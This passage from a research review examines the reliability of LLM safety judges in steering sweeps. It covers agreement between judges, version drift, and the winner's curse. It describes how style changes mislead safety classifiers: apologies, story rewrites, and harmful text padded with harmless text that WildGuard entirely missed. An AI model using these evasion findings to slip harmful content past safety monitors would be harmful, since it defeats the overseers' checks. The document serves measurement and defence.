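Two studies compared judges on the output of steered models and found better agreement. *Genesis Steering* used many vectors and coefficients to push two 8-billion-parameter models towards complying with harmful requests. The judge, Gemma 2 27B, labelled 45,200 of the responses. The researchers then labelled the same responses with the HarmBench classifier, which the benchmark's creators trained to identify harmful responses. The two agreed on 94.9 percent, with a kappa of 0.74. The judge labelled 10.0 percent as compliance, and the classifier labelled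 11.5 percent as harmful.

Those rates are close, but the two scorers disagreed about some individual responses. The figures imply that about 8.2 percent of responses were flagged by both, another 3.3 percent by the classifier alone, and 1.8 percent by the judge alone. The judge did not count as compliance almost three in ten of the responses that the classifier called harmful. Some of this disagreement may come from a difference in their tasks, since the judge had to decide whether a response began to fulfil the request, not whether it was harmful.

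Even so, a kappa of 0.74 between two different models is higher than the average of 0.62 that Zhang found between two prompts for the same model. This may be because strong steering tends to produce plain refusals, plain compliance or gibberish, which are easier to label than a paraphrase of a copyrighted text. The comparison also pools all the coefficients, including extreme ones, so it does not show whether the two scorers would lead to the same choice of coefficient when neighbouring ones have similar scores.

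*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) examined more directly whether judges rank methods in the same order. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 independently scored the output of several steering methods for quality and for how well it expressed a target concept. They did not score harmfulness. One judge was consistently more generous and another more severe, but all three ranked the methods in much the same order. Across all the output, the judges' agreement (alpha) was 0.81.

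That figure covers methods with very different levels of agreement. For one small model, alpha was 0.83 on the output of a LoRA correction but only 0.33 on the output of a model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the second model may express concepts more subtly, which makes them harder to score. Judges can therefore agree on the best method but disagree on the best setting for a given method, especially if its outputs are subtle and its settings are close together.

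*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges on 3,150 responses from a Llama 3 model in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled about 13 percent of the responses unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about 15 percent. Both judges found the most unsafe responses in Swahili, followed by Italian, and the fewest in English, but they ranked some of the languages in between differently. GPT-4o labelled 39 Bengali and 34 Korean responses unsafe, while Haiku labelled 44 Bengali and 49 Korean responses unsafe.

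### Level shifts and rank changes

A *level shift* is a difference between judges that raises or lowers the rates of all settings together, while a *rank change* is one that alters the order of the settings. The rule a team uses to choose a setting determines which of these differences affects its choice.

In this invented example, a team scores four steering coefficients with three judges. Judge B is stricter than judge A, and every rate it gives is 1.5 points higher. Judge C has the same average rate as judge A but ranks the last two coefficients in the opposite order.

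| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1 | 9.0% | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Coefficient 2 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Coefficient 3 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Coefficient 4 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Choice under "lowest rate" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Choice under "mildest coefficient below 5%" | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the team wants the lowest rate, replacing judge A with judge B makes no difference, because 4 remains the best coefficient. If it wants the mildest coefficient with a rate below 5 percent, so as to refuse as few harmless requests as possible, the replacement changes the choice from 3 to 4. Both judges give coefficient 4 a lower rate than coefficient 3, but under judge B the rate for coefficient 3 is no longer below 5 percent. Replacing judge A with judge C changes which coefficient has the lowest rate, but the choice under the 5 percent rule is still 3. Judge C's average rate gives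 no sign of this problem.

Small level shifts can change whether a setting passes a cut-off. GPT-4.1 was one of the least sensitive models in Zhang's experiment, but it would have passed a limit of 5 percent under only seven of the twelve prompts. Its rate under the other five was 5.0 to 5.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 4.8 percent under one prompt and 21.9 percent under another. A statement that a setting is "below 5 percent harmful" therefore means little unless readers know the judge and its exact instructions.

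The "lowest rate" rule can also produce ties, because a very lenient judge may find no harmful responses at several settings. For example, under Zhang's six overall-assessment prompts, MiniMax M2's rate never exceeded 0.5 percent, or about two responses in 400, so two settings at that level would be impossible to tell apart.

A stricter judge rarely raises every harmful rate by the same amount. When Zhang replaced the judge prompt beginning with "Assess" with the one beginning with "Determine", the share of responses judged harmful rose by 17 points for DeepSeek V3, 11 for GLM-5 and 0.2 for GPT-4.1. A stricter prompt mainly adds borderline responses to the harmful count, so the rate rises more for models that produce many of them. This usually widens the gaps between settings without changing their order, because a setting that produces more borderline responses tends to produce more clearly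 harmful ones too.

A difference in strictness alone can change which setting looks safer. Suppose 3 percent of one setting's responses are clearly harmful and another 6 percent are borderline, while a second setting has 5 percent clearly harmful and 1 percent borderline. With a lenient judge that counts only the clear cases, the rates are 3 and 5 percent, so the first setting looks safer. A strict judge that also counts borderline cases gives rates of 9 and 6 percent, which makes the second look safer. Both judges are consistent, and the right choice depends on whether the team considers borderline responses harmful. Judges can also differ because the style of a response misleads one of them, and no definition of harm justifies a reversal caused by that error.

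### Running the same judge twice

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70 percent at temperature 1, where their word choice is more random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges score each answer three times. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

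Changed verdicts matter more in a sweep when there are many of them and the settings are close. Suppose a judge rescores 200 responses from each setting and changes 5 percent of its verdicts, or ten per setting. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the number of harmful labels for a setting typically moves by about √10, or three responses. The lead of one setting over another typically moves by about √20, or four to five. In the invented sweep at the start, α = 4 led α = 2 by six responses, so rescoring would occasionally reverse their order. If 30 percent of verdicts changed, the lead would typically move by about 11 responses, and rescoring would often reverse the order.

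Safety judges can give consistent results. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that include images, scored the same outputs three times for safety awareness and helpfulness. The scores barely changed for most models, and the variation was small compared with the differences between models. *Genesis Steering* does not have its judge write any text. It takes the most probable of four possible labels, so the result does not depend on a random draw. The chosen label had an average probability of 0.99 and fell below 0.9 for only 3 percent of responses.

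Even when scores vary little between runs, the variation can be larger than the difference between two models. *MÖVE* ran GPT-4o-mini ten times on 200 examples from each of its tasks, none of them about harmfulness. The 95 percent intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking.

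Teams that want to measure this variation need to save the responses and submit them to the judge again. If they rerun the whole sweep, the tested model writes new responses, which also vary, so a changed rate could come from the model, the judge or both. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied the variation in models' responses and found that a label based on one response per request matched the label based on many responses 92.5 percent of the time.

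### When a hosted judge changes

Many judges are commercial models that run on a provider's servers, and the provider can update or withdraw them. The software between the researcher and the model can change too. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge began to label answers differently within a day, although the researchers had changed nothing. The program they used to reach the model had updated itself and now placed about 520 extra tokens before their prompt, which probably caused the change. A Claude judge that rescored the same 150 answers kept 95.3 percent of its decisions about whether an answer endorsed a bias.

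The most detailed measurements come from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study made five comparisons between an older model and a newer one from the same provider. In all five, the average grade shifted by more than chance could explain, with a largest shift of 133 points. One judge's provider restricted access to it after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

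The twelve judges' average grades for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Correlations would not have revealed this difference, because all twelve had similar correlations with human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. Running a judge several times and averaging its grades made the grades more stable but did not remove their bias.

A new version of a judge can change its rankings as well as the level of its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) first had judges score the same items twice with the same version. Tau between the two rankings was mostly between 0.68 and 0.82, but only 0.34 for one Mistral version. Between different versions, tau was lower for all three families of judges, and the rate of flips was higher than in same-version reruns by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. A judge's family name and prompt are therefore not enough to identify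 it.

Changing the judge partway through a sweep is especially harmful because a difference in overall strictness can then change how the settings rank. In the four-coefficient example, suppose the team scores coefficients 1 to 3 with judge A, and the provider then silently replaces it with the stricter judge B. Coefficient 4 now gets 4.5 percent instead of 3.0, so coefficient 3 appears best at 4.0 percent. Coefficient 4 would have ranked best if either judge had scored all four. This error can affect sweeps that run over several days or add new settings to old results.

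Researchers can look for such changes by regularly rescoring a fixed set of saved outputs. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Yes-or-no harmfulness labels carry less information than grades out of 1,000, so they may need a larger set. On 100 saved responses, a rise from 12 to 15 percent labeled harmful is a difference of only three labels, hardly more than the random variation of a judge that changes 5 percent of its verdicts. A shift in the score of newly generated responses is harder to interpret, since either the judge or the tested model may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these two causes apart, using a real change of judge model and a deliberately stricter prompt as test cases.

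*QuantiBias* locked its Gemini program to one version, turned off automatic updates and made the steadier Claude model its main judge. When a comparison included answers from before and after the update, it rescored both sets on the same day. In a sweep, the equivalent is to save the responses from every setting and score them in one batch in random order, so that any change in the judge during scoring affects all settings about equally.

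## Judge errors that change with the setting

Even a fixed judge can be more accurate at some settings than at others. A larger steering coefficient may make harmful answers rarer, but it can also make responses shorter, more apologetic, less fluent or less relevant to the request. Any of these changes can affect whether a judge labels a response harmful. The term D_k in the formula for a judged score represents this setting-dependent error.

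### How the worse setting can win

Suppose a team compares two settings on 1,000 responses each. Setting A produces harmful responses 6 percent of the time and setting B 7 percent. The judge wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless responses in both settings. But it catches 90 percent of the harmful responses at A and only 50 percent at B, perhaps because cautious language surrounds the harmful answers at B.

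| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 60 | 70 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 54 | 35 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 28 | 28 |
| Judged harmful-response rate | 8.2% | 6.3% |

A is safer than B by 1 percentage point, but the judge's scores make B look safer by almost 2. If the judge had caught 70 percent of harmful responses at both settings, the measured rates would have been 7.0 percent for A and 7.7 percent for B, and the ranking would have been correct. The change in the judge's error between settings adds 1.2 points to A's measured rate and subtracts 1.4 from B's.

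B looks safer than A whenever the judge catches less than about 78 percent of B's harmful responses. If the judge caught only 50 percent, B would look safer even if its true rate of harmful responses were 11 percent, nearly twice A's.

Using more prompts would make the wrong choice more likely. With 200 prompts per setting, A would sometimes come out ahead by chance, but with 10,000, B would come out ahead almost every time. Recovering the true rates would require people to label responses from both settings.

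The team can also make this mistake when comparing only two candidates, whereas a lucky score becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. When the team sweeps over a single number, the style of the responses often changes gradually, so the judge's error may drift in one direction and favour stronger or weaker settings.

For this to happen outside an invented example, settings have to change the style of responses, and style has to change the judge's verdicts. There is good evidence for each effect separately, but the studies described below did not use human labels to measure a judge's sensitivity at every setting of a safety sweep, so they don't show how often the winner changes.

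### What else changes as steering gets stronger

The broadest measurements of side effects come from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the models bring a chosen concept into their responses, and there were 500 concepts in all. For most steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths. Their set of tests, SteerScope, has eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. They averaged the damage over all eleven:

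side effect at strength α = (1/11) Σ_j (x_j(0) − x_j(α)) / s_j

Here x_j(α) is the score on measure j at strength α, oriented so that higher is better, and s_j is the width of that measure's scale. A value of 0.10 means the scores fell by an average of 10 percent of their scales.

Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. One of the most effective methods raised the score for expressing the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one. Its average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method on either model expressed the concepts more strongly than a written instruction without also causing more side effects.

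The average hides differences that matter for judging. On English requests to the smaller model, adding a learned vector lowered relevance by 0.54 points and fluency by 0.35, both on scales from 0 to 2. A LoRA correction lowered relevance by 0.30 but fluency by only 0.03, so its responses strayed from the request but still read well. These losses occurred at the strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, so they are not limited to extreme strengths.

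The same coefficient can also degrade responses more on other prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods they compared on the smaller model, and fluency fell further for 9. For the simplest method, which adds the difference between two average hidden states, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. If a team has checked a judge's accuracy on English responses, the responses it scores in another language may therefore be much less fluent at the same setting.

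Weak steering sometimes had the side effect of improving scores on other tasks. In a test of general knowledge, reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the effect depends on the concept and not just on the strength of the steering. A team therefore cannot assume that responses at a low coefficient are a milder version of those at a high one.

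These experiments steered towards ordinary concepts, not safety, and language models supplied several of the scores. GPT-4o-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency. In an earlier study with the same instructions, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another (0.57), but neither correlation is high. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether answers to harmful requests were unsafe, so a change in that score at high steering strength could partly reflect a change in the judge's errors.

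Other sweeps show similar damage. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20. The target trait peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. The trait may really have declined, or the automated evaluator may have been unable to recognise it in broken text. A fall in judged harmfulness at a large coefficient is ambiguous in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also reports that fluency and formatting scores fell as the coefficient grew when steering towards seven types of question.

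*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering produced an extreme persona than when it moved the model towards neutral behaviour. But suppressing a trait too strongly also made text less coherent, so a vector meant to suppress harmful behaviour can also degrade the text.

A filter's threshold works differently because the filter doesn't change the text of the responses it lets through. It can still change the judge's sensitivity by changing which harmful responses remain. Suppose a model gives 60 blunt harmful answers, of which the judge catches 95 percent, and 40 subtle ones, of which it catches half, for an overall rate of 77 percent. If the filter blocks all the blunt answers and ten of the subtle ones, the judge catches only half of the rest, so the filter looks more effective than it is.

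Such errors are less likely to reverse the order of two thresholds. If a team applies both to the same saved responses, the stricter one only replaces more of them with refusals, so it cannot increase the true harm. The judged rate cannot rise either, as long as the judge labels those refusals harmless. These errors can still make a threshold appear to meet a target such as "below 5 percent", or make a filter look better than a steering method. There is less evidence about LoRA rank, because Yang and colleagues tested only rank 4.

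### When responses break down

A response that breaks down into repetition is usually harmless, but judges differ in how they score it. A judge that scores it as harmless would reward a coefficient that breaks the model. That coefficient would be penalised by a judge with instructions like those of Luo and colleagues, which classify gibberish as dangerous.

Many researchers therefore require a minimum level of coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models malicious instructions and steered them towards honesty and compassion. They used the same judge, GPT-oss-120B, to score both the desired trait and coherence. They then chose the layer and coefficient with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence to at least 90 percent of the level of an unsteered model with good instructions.

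Herbster and colleagues also measured, without a judge, how far the steered responses were in meaning from the well-instructed model's responses and how predictable the steered text was to the model without steering. Both measures supported the choices made with the judge's scores. They do not measure honesty directly, but they can show when a setting has moved the text far from what the model normally writes.

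A minimum for single responses may miss problems that appear later in a conversation. Herbster and colleagues chose settings on single responses, then tested them in conversations of five or ten turns. Adding the same vector everywhere caused a lot of repetition, both within responses and between turns. Two methods that corrected only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary caused much less. A judge given one response at a time could not detect repetition between turns.

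Another approach is to discard incoherent responses before judging. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a coherence check to do this and left those responses out of its rates. This avoids asking the judge about incoherent text but changes what the rate measures. If a setting produces 50 harmful, 550 harmless and 400 incoherent responses, its harmful-response rate is 5 percent of all responses but 8.3 percent of the coherent ones. Two settings can therefore rank in a different order depending on which rate a team uses, especially if one produces incoherent responses much more often. Reporting the share of discarded responses for each setting makes such cases visible.

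The same study compared the judge's labels with human labels and found that the judge labelled many responses as compliance that people had labelled as refusals, but made few of the opposite errors. The first kind of error matters more at settings that produce many refusals. If the judge mistakes long, explanatory refusals for compliance but recognises short ones, a stronger coefficient could lower the score simply by making refusals shorter.

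### How style changes a verdict

Apologies are common in refusals, so a judge may learn to associate them with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 general-purpose judges with 4,606 responses to safety-related requests. They paired each response with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then continued with the original text. The judge had to pick the safer version or declare a tie, and a tie was always the right answer because the harmful content was identical.

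Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the version with the apology. The researchers measured this bias as the share of comparisons that version won minus the share it lost. The bias was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and between 39 and 76 for the other seven. Command R had the opposite bias, at −49 points, and Command R Plus had almost none.

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to every response from one model changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, with GPT-4 Turbo again the most affected judge. The win rate changed by only 1 to 4 points with three other judges, and it fell by 8 points with Command R. Judges apparently rely less on the apology when the responses differ in substance. However, neighbouring settings in a sweep often give similar answers to the same request, so the larger biases may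 be relevant if a team asks the judge to compare those answers directly. Most sweeps label each response separately, which this study did not test.

A weak intervention could plausibly produce a false apology followed by a full answer. Herbster and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A coefficient just large enough to trigger "I'm sorry" might not stop the answer that follows.

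Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily better at resisting such cues. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for apologies. Its accuracy would then drop at a setting that adds apologies without removing the harm. In their tests, combining several judges reduced the influence of these cues but did not eliminate it.

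In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested single yes-or-no labels, which are closer to a typical sweep. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, formal news or stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing any judge's labels agreed with the original labels at least 99 percent of the time. The rewriting had therefore barely changed the responses' harmfulness, so any large change in a judge's verdicts was an error.

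Bullet points made little difference, but stories misled three of the four judges:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 50: original → story | Harmless responses flagged, of 50: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |

The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell from 88 to 64 percent. This drop is smaller than the one from 90 to 50 percent in the example of settings A and B, but it is still large enough to reverse the order of A and B. With a sensitivity of 88 percent for A and 64 percent for B, and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, the judge would report 8.1 percent for A and 7.3 percent for B.

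The changes in false alarms could matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose 6 percent of responses are truly harmful in each of two settings, one producing responses in the original style and the other producing stories. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 26 percent of responses in the first setting and 17 percent in the second. Llama Guard 3 would flag 17 and 23 percent, so a different setting would look safer under each judge, even though neither is. This calculation depends on each judge's false alarms changing by only three or four out of 50 harmless responses, which could be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's twelve additional misses are much harder to attribute to chance.

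The length of added text seems to affect judges less than its content. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made responses longer without changing their meaning, a model's win rate changed by no more than about 2 points under any judge. But when Eiras and colleagues surrounded harmful responses with unrelated harmless text, WildGuard missed all 50, and Llama Guard 3 missed 14 instead of 2. They added this text to mislead the judge, but a model that adds long disclaimers or general advice may dilute harmful content in a similar way.

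*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the answers were equally correct. The study concerned correctness, so it does not show whether hedging makes a harmful response look safer or a harmless one look worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents, and found that none was reliable in every area. Superficial changes in formatting, wording or length could cause failures.

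### Why better instructions may not help

Telling the judge to ignore apologies, or to count partial help as harmful, works only if the judge follows the new definition. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them different safety rules for the same material. One set of rules classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter set classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information.

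On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on average, although the new rules required them to change more than 15 percent. Their accuracy under the new rules fell by up to 15 points. Under the original rules, they did about as well without the definition. This suggests the judges had been relying on an idea of safety learned in training, which happened to match the definition.

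Most of the judges succeeded when the rules declared only ball sports unsafe, so their errors were not simply a failure to follow instructions. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the rules changed, though still less often than they should have. Most of these tests involved only users' requests, but tests that included responses gave similar results.

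These results are compatible with Zhang's finding that rewording a judge's prompt can move a harmful-response rate by 24 points. Zhang's prompts all had essentially the same definition of harm, and a judge can be sensitive to wording yet still fail to adopt a new definition.

A judge with a fixed definition of safety can mislead a team that is sweeping coefficients. Suppose the team counts partial instructions with a disclaimer as harmful, but the judge labels them safe whatever its prompt says. A moderate coefficient that turns full answers into partial ones would then look successful. A stronger coefficient that produces refusals instead would score little better, and the team might reject it because the model refuses too many harmless requests.

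### Judges near chance on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contains one of the largest comparisons of safety judges with human labels. The researchers collected responses to 100 harmful requests, some plain and others jailbreaks, from four models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated willingness to help, so dangerous instructions counted as harmful even if they would not work.

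Some figures in the paper conflict. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, but one passage gives 6,442. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages, which should be 22 percent harmful and 78 percent harmless. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the labels.

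They tested four judges that other researchers had trained to assess safety: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The test used 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The judges' average accuracy was close to that, at 57 percent according to the text and 53 percent according to a caption.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. On plain requests from the same list, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58 percent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The same kind of difference in error rates makes comparisons between settings unreliable, although models differ from one another in more ways than neighbouring settings do.

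Moving the judges' cut-offs would not have solved the problem. When JailJudge scored Llama-3.1-8B's responses for harmfulness, the probability that a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the type of jailbreak. Guessing would give 0.5, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups well.

The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. In a *leave-one-out test*, the researchers took each judge in turn and measured its accuracy on the responses that the other three had all labelled wrongly. Judges with overall accuracies of 51 to 59 percent were right on only 17 to 30 percent of these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, the two accuracies would be about the same. When exactly one of the other three judges was right, accuracy was still only 34 to 45 percent.

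Part of this overlap may occur simply because two judges that label nearly everything harmful will both be wrong about the same harmless responses, even if they share no subtler weakness. Whatever the cause, if a team checks its choice of setting with a second judge, agreement between the two could come from a shared mistake. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

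The near-chance accuracy was measured only on responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so it does not apply to model output in general. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals. A judge that classified all of them correctly and guessed on the other 100 would still be right about 95 percent of the time. The study is therefore compatible with the high accuracy that Guan and colleagues found on a broader sample.

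Even so, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time can give a badly wrong harmful-response rate. If 22 of those 100 difficult responses are harmful and the judge flags half of the 100 at random, the measured rate will be 5 percent when the true rate is 2.2 percent. The accuracy test also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, whereas most responses in a typical sweep are harmless, so false alarms affect the measured rate more.

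Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the study cannot show how much harm that judge missed. It can show whether the other four judges recognised the harmful responses that StrongREJECT caught, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones it missed. The study is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about the drop in sensitivity that made setting B win.

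The researchers also did not test models with an added safety method. They note that one such method trains a model to produce meaningless text instead of unsafe text, which may make judging even harder. Other methods may make judging easier by turning ambiguous answers into plain refusals.

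## Why the best score in a sweep is too good

Even with a perfect judge, the winning setting's score would be too good on average. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs because a setting is more likely to have the lowest measured harmful-response rate if luck has lowered its measured rate. Below, "true rate" means the rate that the same judge would report with unlimited prompts and responses, which separates this effect from the judge's systematic errors.

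### Settings of equal quality

Suppose a team scores K settings that all have the same true rate T. If the chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the measured rate of setting k is

P_k = T + eZ_k

where e is the standard error of each score and Z_k is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of K such draws is, on average, as far below zero as the highest is above it. The expected score of the winner is therefore

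T − eM_K

where M_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. All K draws fall below a value z with probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the probability that one draw does. It follows that

M_K = ∫ z · KΦ(z)^(K−1) φ(z) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. M_K is 0 for one setting, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. It grows slowly, reaching only about 2.5 for 110 settings, the size of Hundia and colleagues' sweeps.

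At a true rate of 10 percent, a score based on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If 16 settings all had this true rate and each was tested on its own 100 prompts, the best score would average about 4.7 percent, making the winning setting look about 5.3 points safer than it is.

Statisticians knew this effect long before language models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Whoever follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if no single estimate is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs no bell curve. For harmful-response rates, where lower is better, let w be the setting that wins and b the one that is truly safest. Then

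P_w − T_w ≤ P_w − T_b ≤ P_b − T_b

The first step holds because w cannot be truly safer than b, and the second because w has the lowest score. The right-hand side is the chance error of one particular setting, which averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or less, so on average its score is either right or too low. This remains true if the settings differ in quality or their errors are related.

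### When some settings really are better

If the true rates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case by treating true quality as a bell curve too. Let g be the typical spread of the true rates around their average. The measured rates then have a spread of √(g² + e²), and the winner appears to beat the average setting by M_K times that amount. The share of this lead that is real is

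H = g² / (g² + e²)

and the winner looks too safe by the remainder,

(1 − H) · M_K · √(g² + e²)

With no true differences H is 0, which gives eM_K as before.

In a sweep of 16 settings with a noise of 3 points each, H is only 0.1 if the true rates typically differ from the average by 1 point. The winner then appears 5.6 points safer than the average setting but is really about 0.6 points safer. If the true rates typically differ from the average by 3 points, H is 0.5, and the winner appears 7.5 points safer but is really about 3.7 points safer. Larger true differences increase the real gain and reduce the exaggeration.

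The formula suits settings that each have a realistic chance of getting the best score. A coefficient of 0 usually produces too many harmful responses to do so, and including it widens the spread of the true rates without making the best score more reliable. A team that included it could badly overestimate H.

### Scoring every setting on the same prompts

Most teams reuse the same prompts for every setting, which reduces the winner's curse compared with using separate prompts for each. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler that shows why. In it, two options are equally good, and each has an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high that often. If the two errors are always identical, the winner's estimate is too high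 only half the time and is right on average.

Scores on shared prompts fall between these extremes. They can be written as

P_k = T_k + c + η_k

where c is the error that all settings share, for instance because the batch of prompts was unusually hard, and η_k is the error specific to setting k. Since c raises or lowers every score equally, it has no influence on which setting wins. A prompt on which two settings receive the same verdict likewise adds nothing to the difference between them. Only prompts with differing verdicts count.

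Let q be the share of prompts on which the verdicts for two settings differ. On each prompt, the difference between the two verdicts is −1, 0 or +1, and its square averages q. With n prompts, the measured difference between the settings therefore has a variance of

(q − Δ²) / n

where Δ is the true difference. If the settings are equally safe, this is q/n. Both settings contribute half of it, so the noise that matters for the choice is

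e = √(q / 2n)

Suppose again that 16 settings all have a true rate of 10 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two settings would differ on 18 percent of prompts, which brings back the earlier noise of 3 points. In practice a prompt that elicits harm at one coefficient often does so at the next one too. If verdicts differ on only 6 percent of prompts, the results are:

| | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
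|---|---|---|
| Noise specific to each setting | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Expected score of the winner | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| True rate of the winner | 10% | 10% |
| Winner looks too safe by | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |

With 100 prompts, any two settings receive different verdicts on only about six of them, so the winner depends on which settings happen to do well on those few. Using four times as many prompts would halve the exaggeration in the best score, while cutting the sweep from 16 settings to four would reduce it by only about two fifths.

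The winner's score still includes the shared error c, which is typically 2.4 points with 100 prompts. An easy batch could make all 16 settings look that much safer, but a hard batch is just as likely, so c makes the reported rate less certain without biasing it.

### Repeating the judge's verdict

The noise specific to a setting comes from the choice of prompts, the model's sampled responses and variation in the judge's verdicts on the same response. Running the judge again and averaging its verdicts reduces only the last of these.

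Suppose that the judge in the 16-setting example gives a different verdict on 2 percent of responses when it reads them again. This accounts for a third of the noise variance, and with m verdicts per response the noise becomes

e = √((0.02 + 0.01/m) / n)

With 100 prompts, the winner's score overstates its safety by 3.1 points if the judge gives one verdict per response, and by 2.6 points if it gives five. Adding more verdicts would never bring the error below 2.5 points. Using 500 prompts with one verdict each takes the same number of judge calls as 100 prompts with five, and reduces the error to 1.4 points, but the model has to write five times as many responses.

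Judging each response several times helps more when the judge is erratic, and it helps most with borderline responses. It does little at temperature 0, where verdicts rarely change, and it doesn't correct the judge's systematic mistakes.

### An experiment with repeated selection

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The researchers scored these versions on a small set of selection items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a method they call the greedy rule. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used the same selection items throughout.

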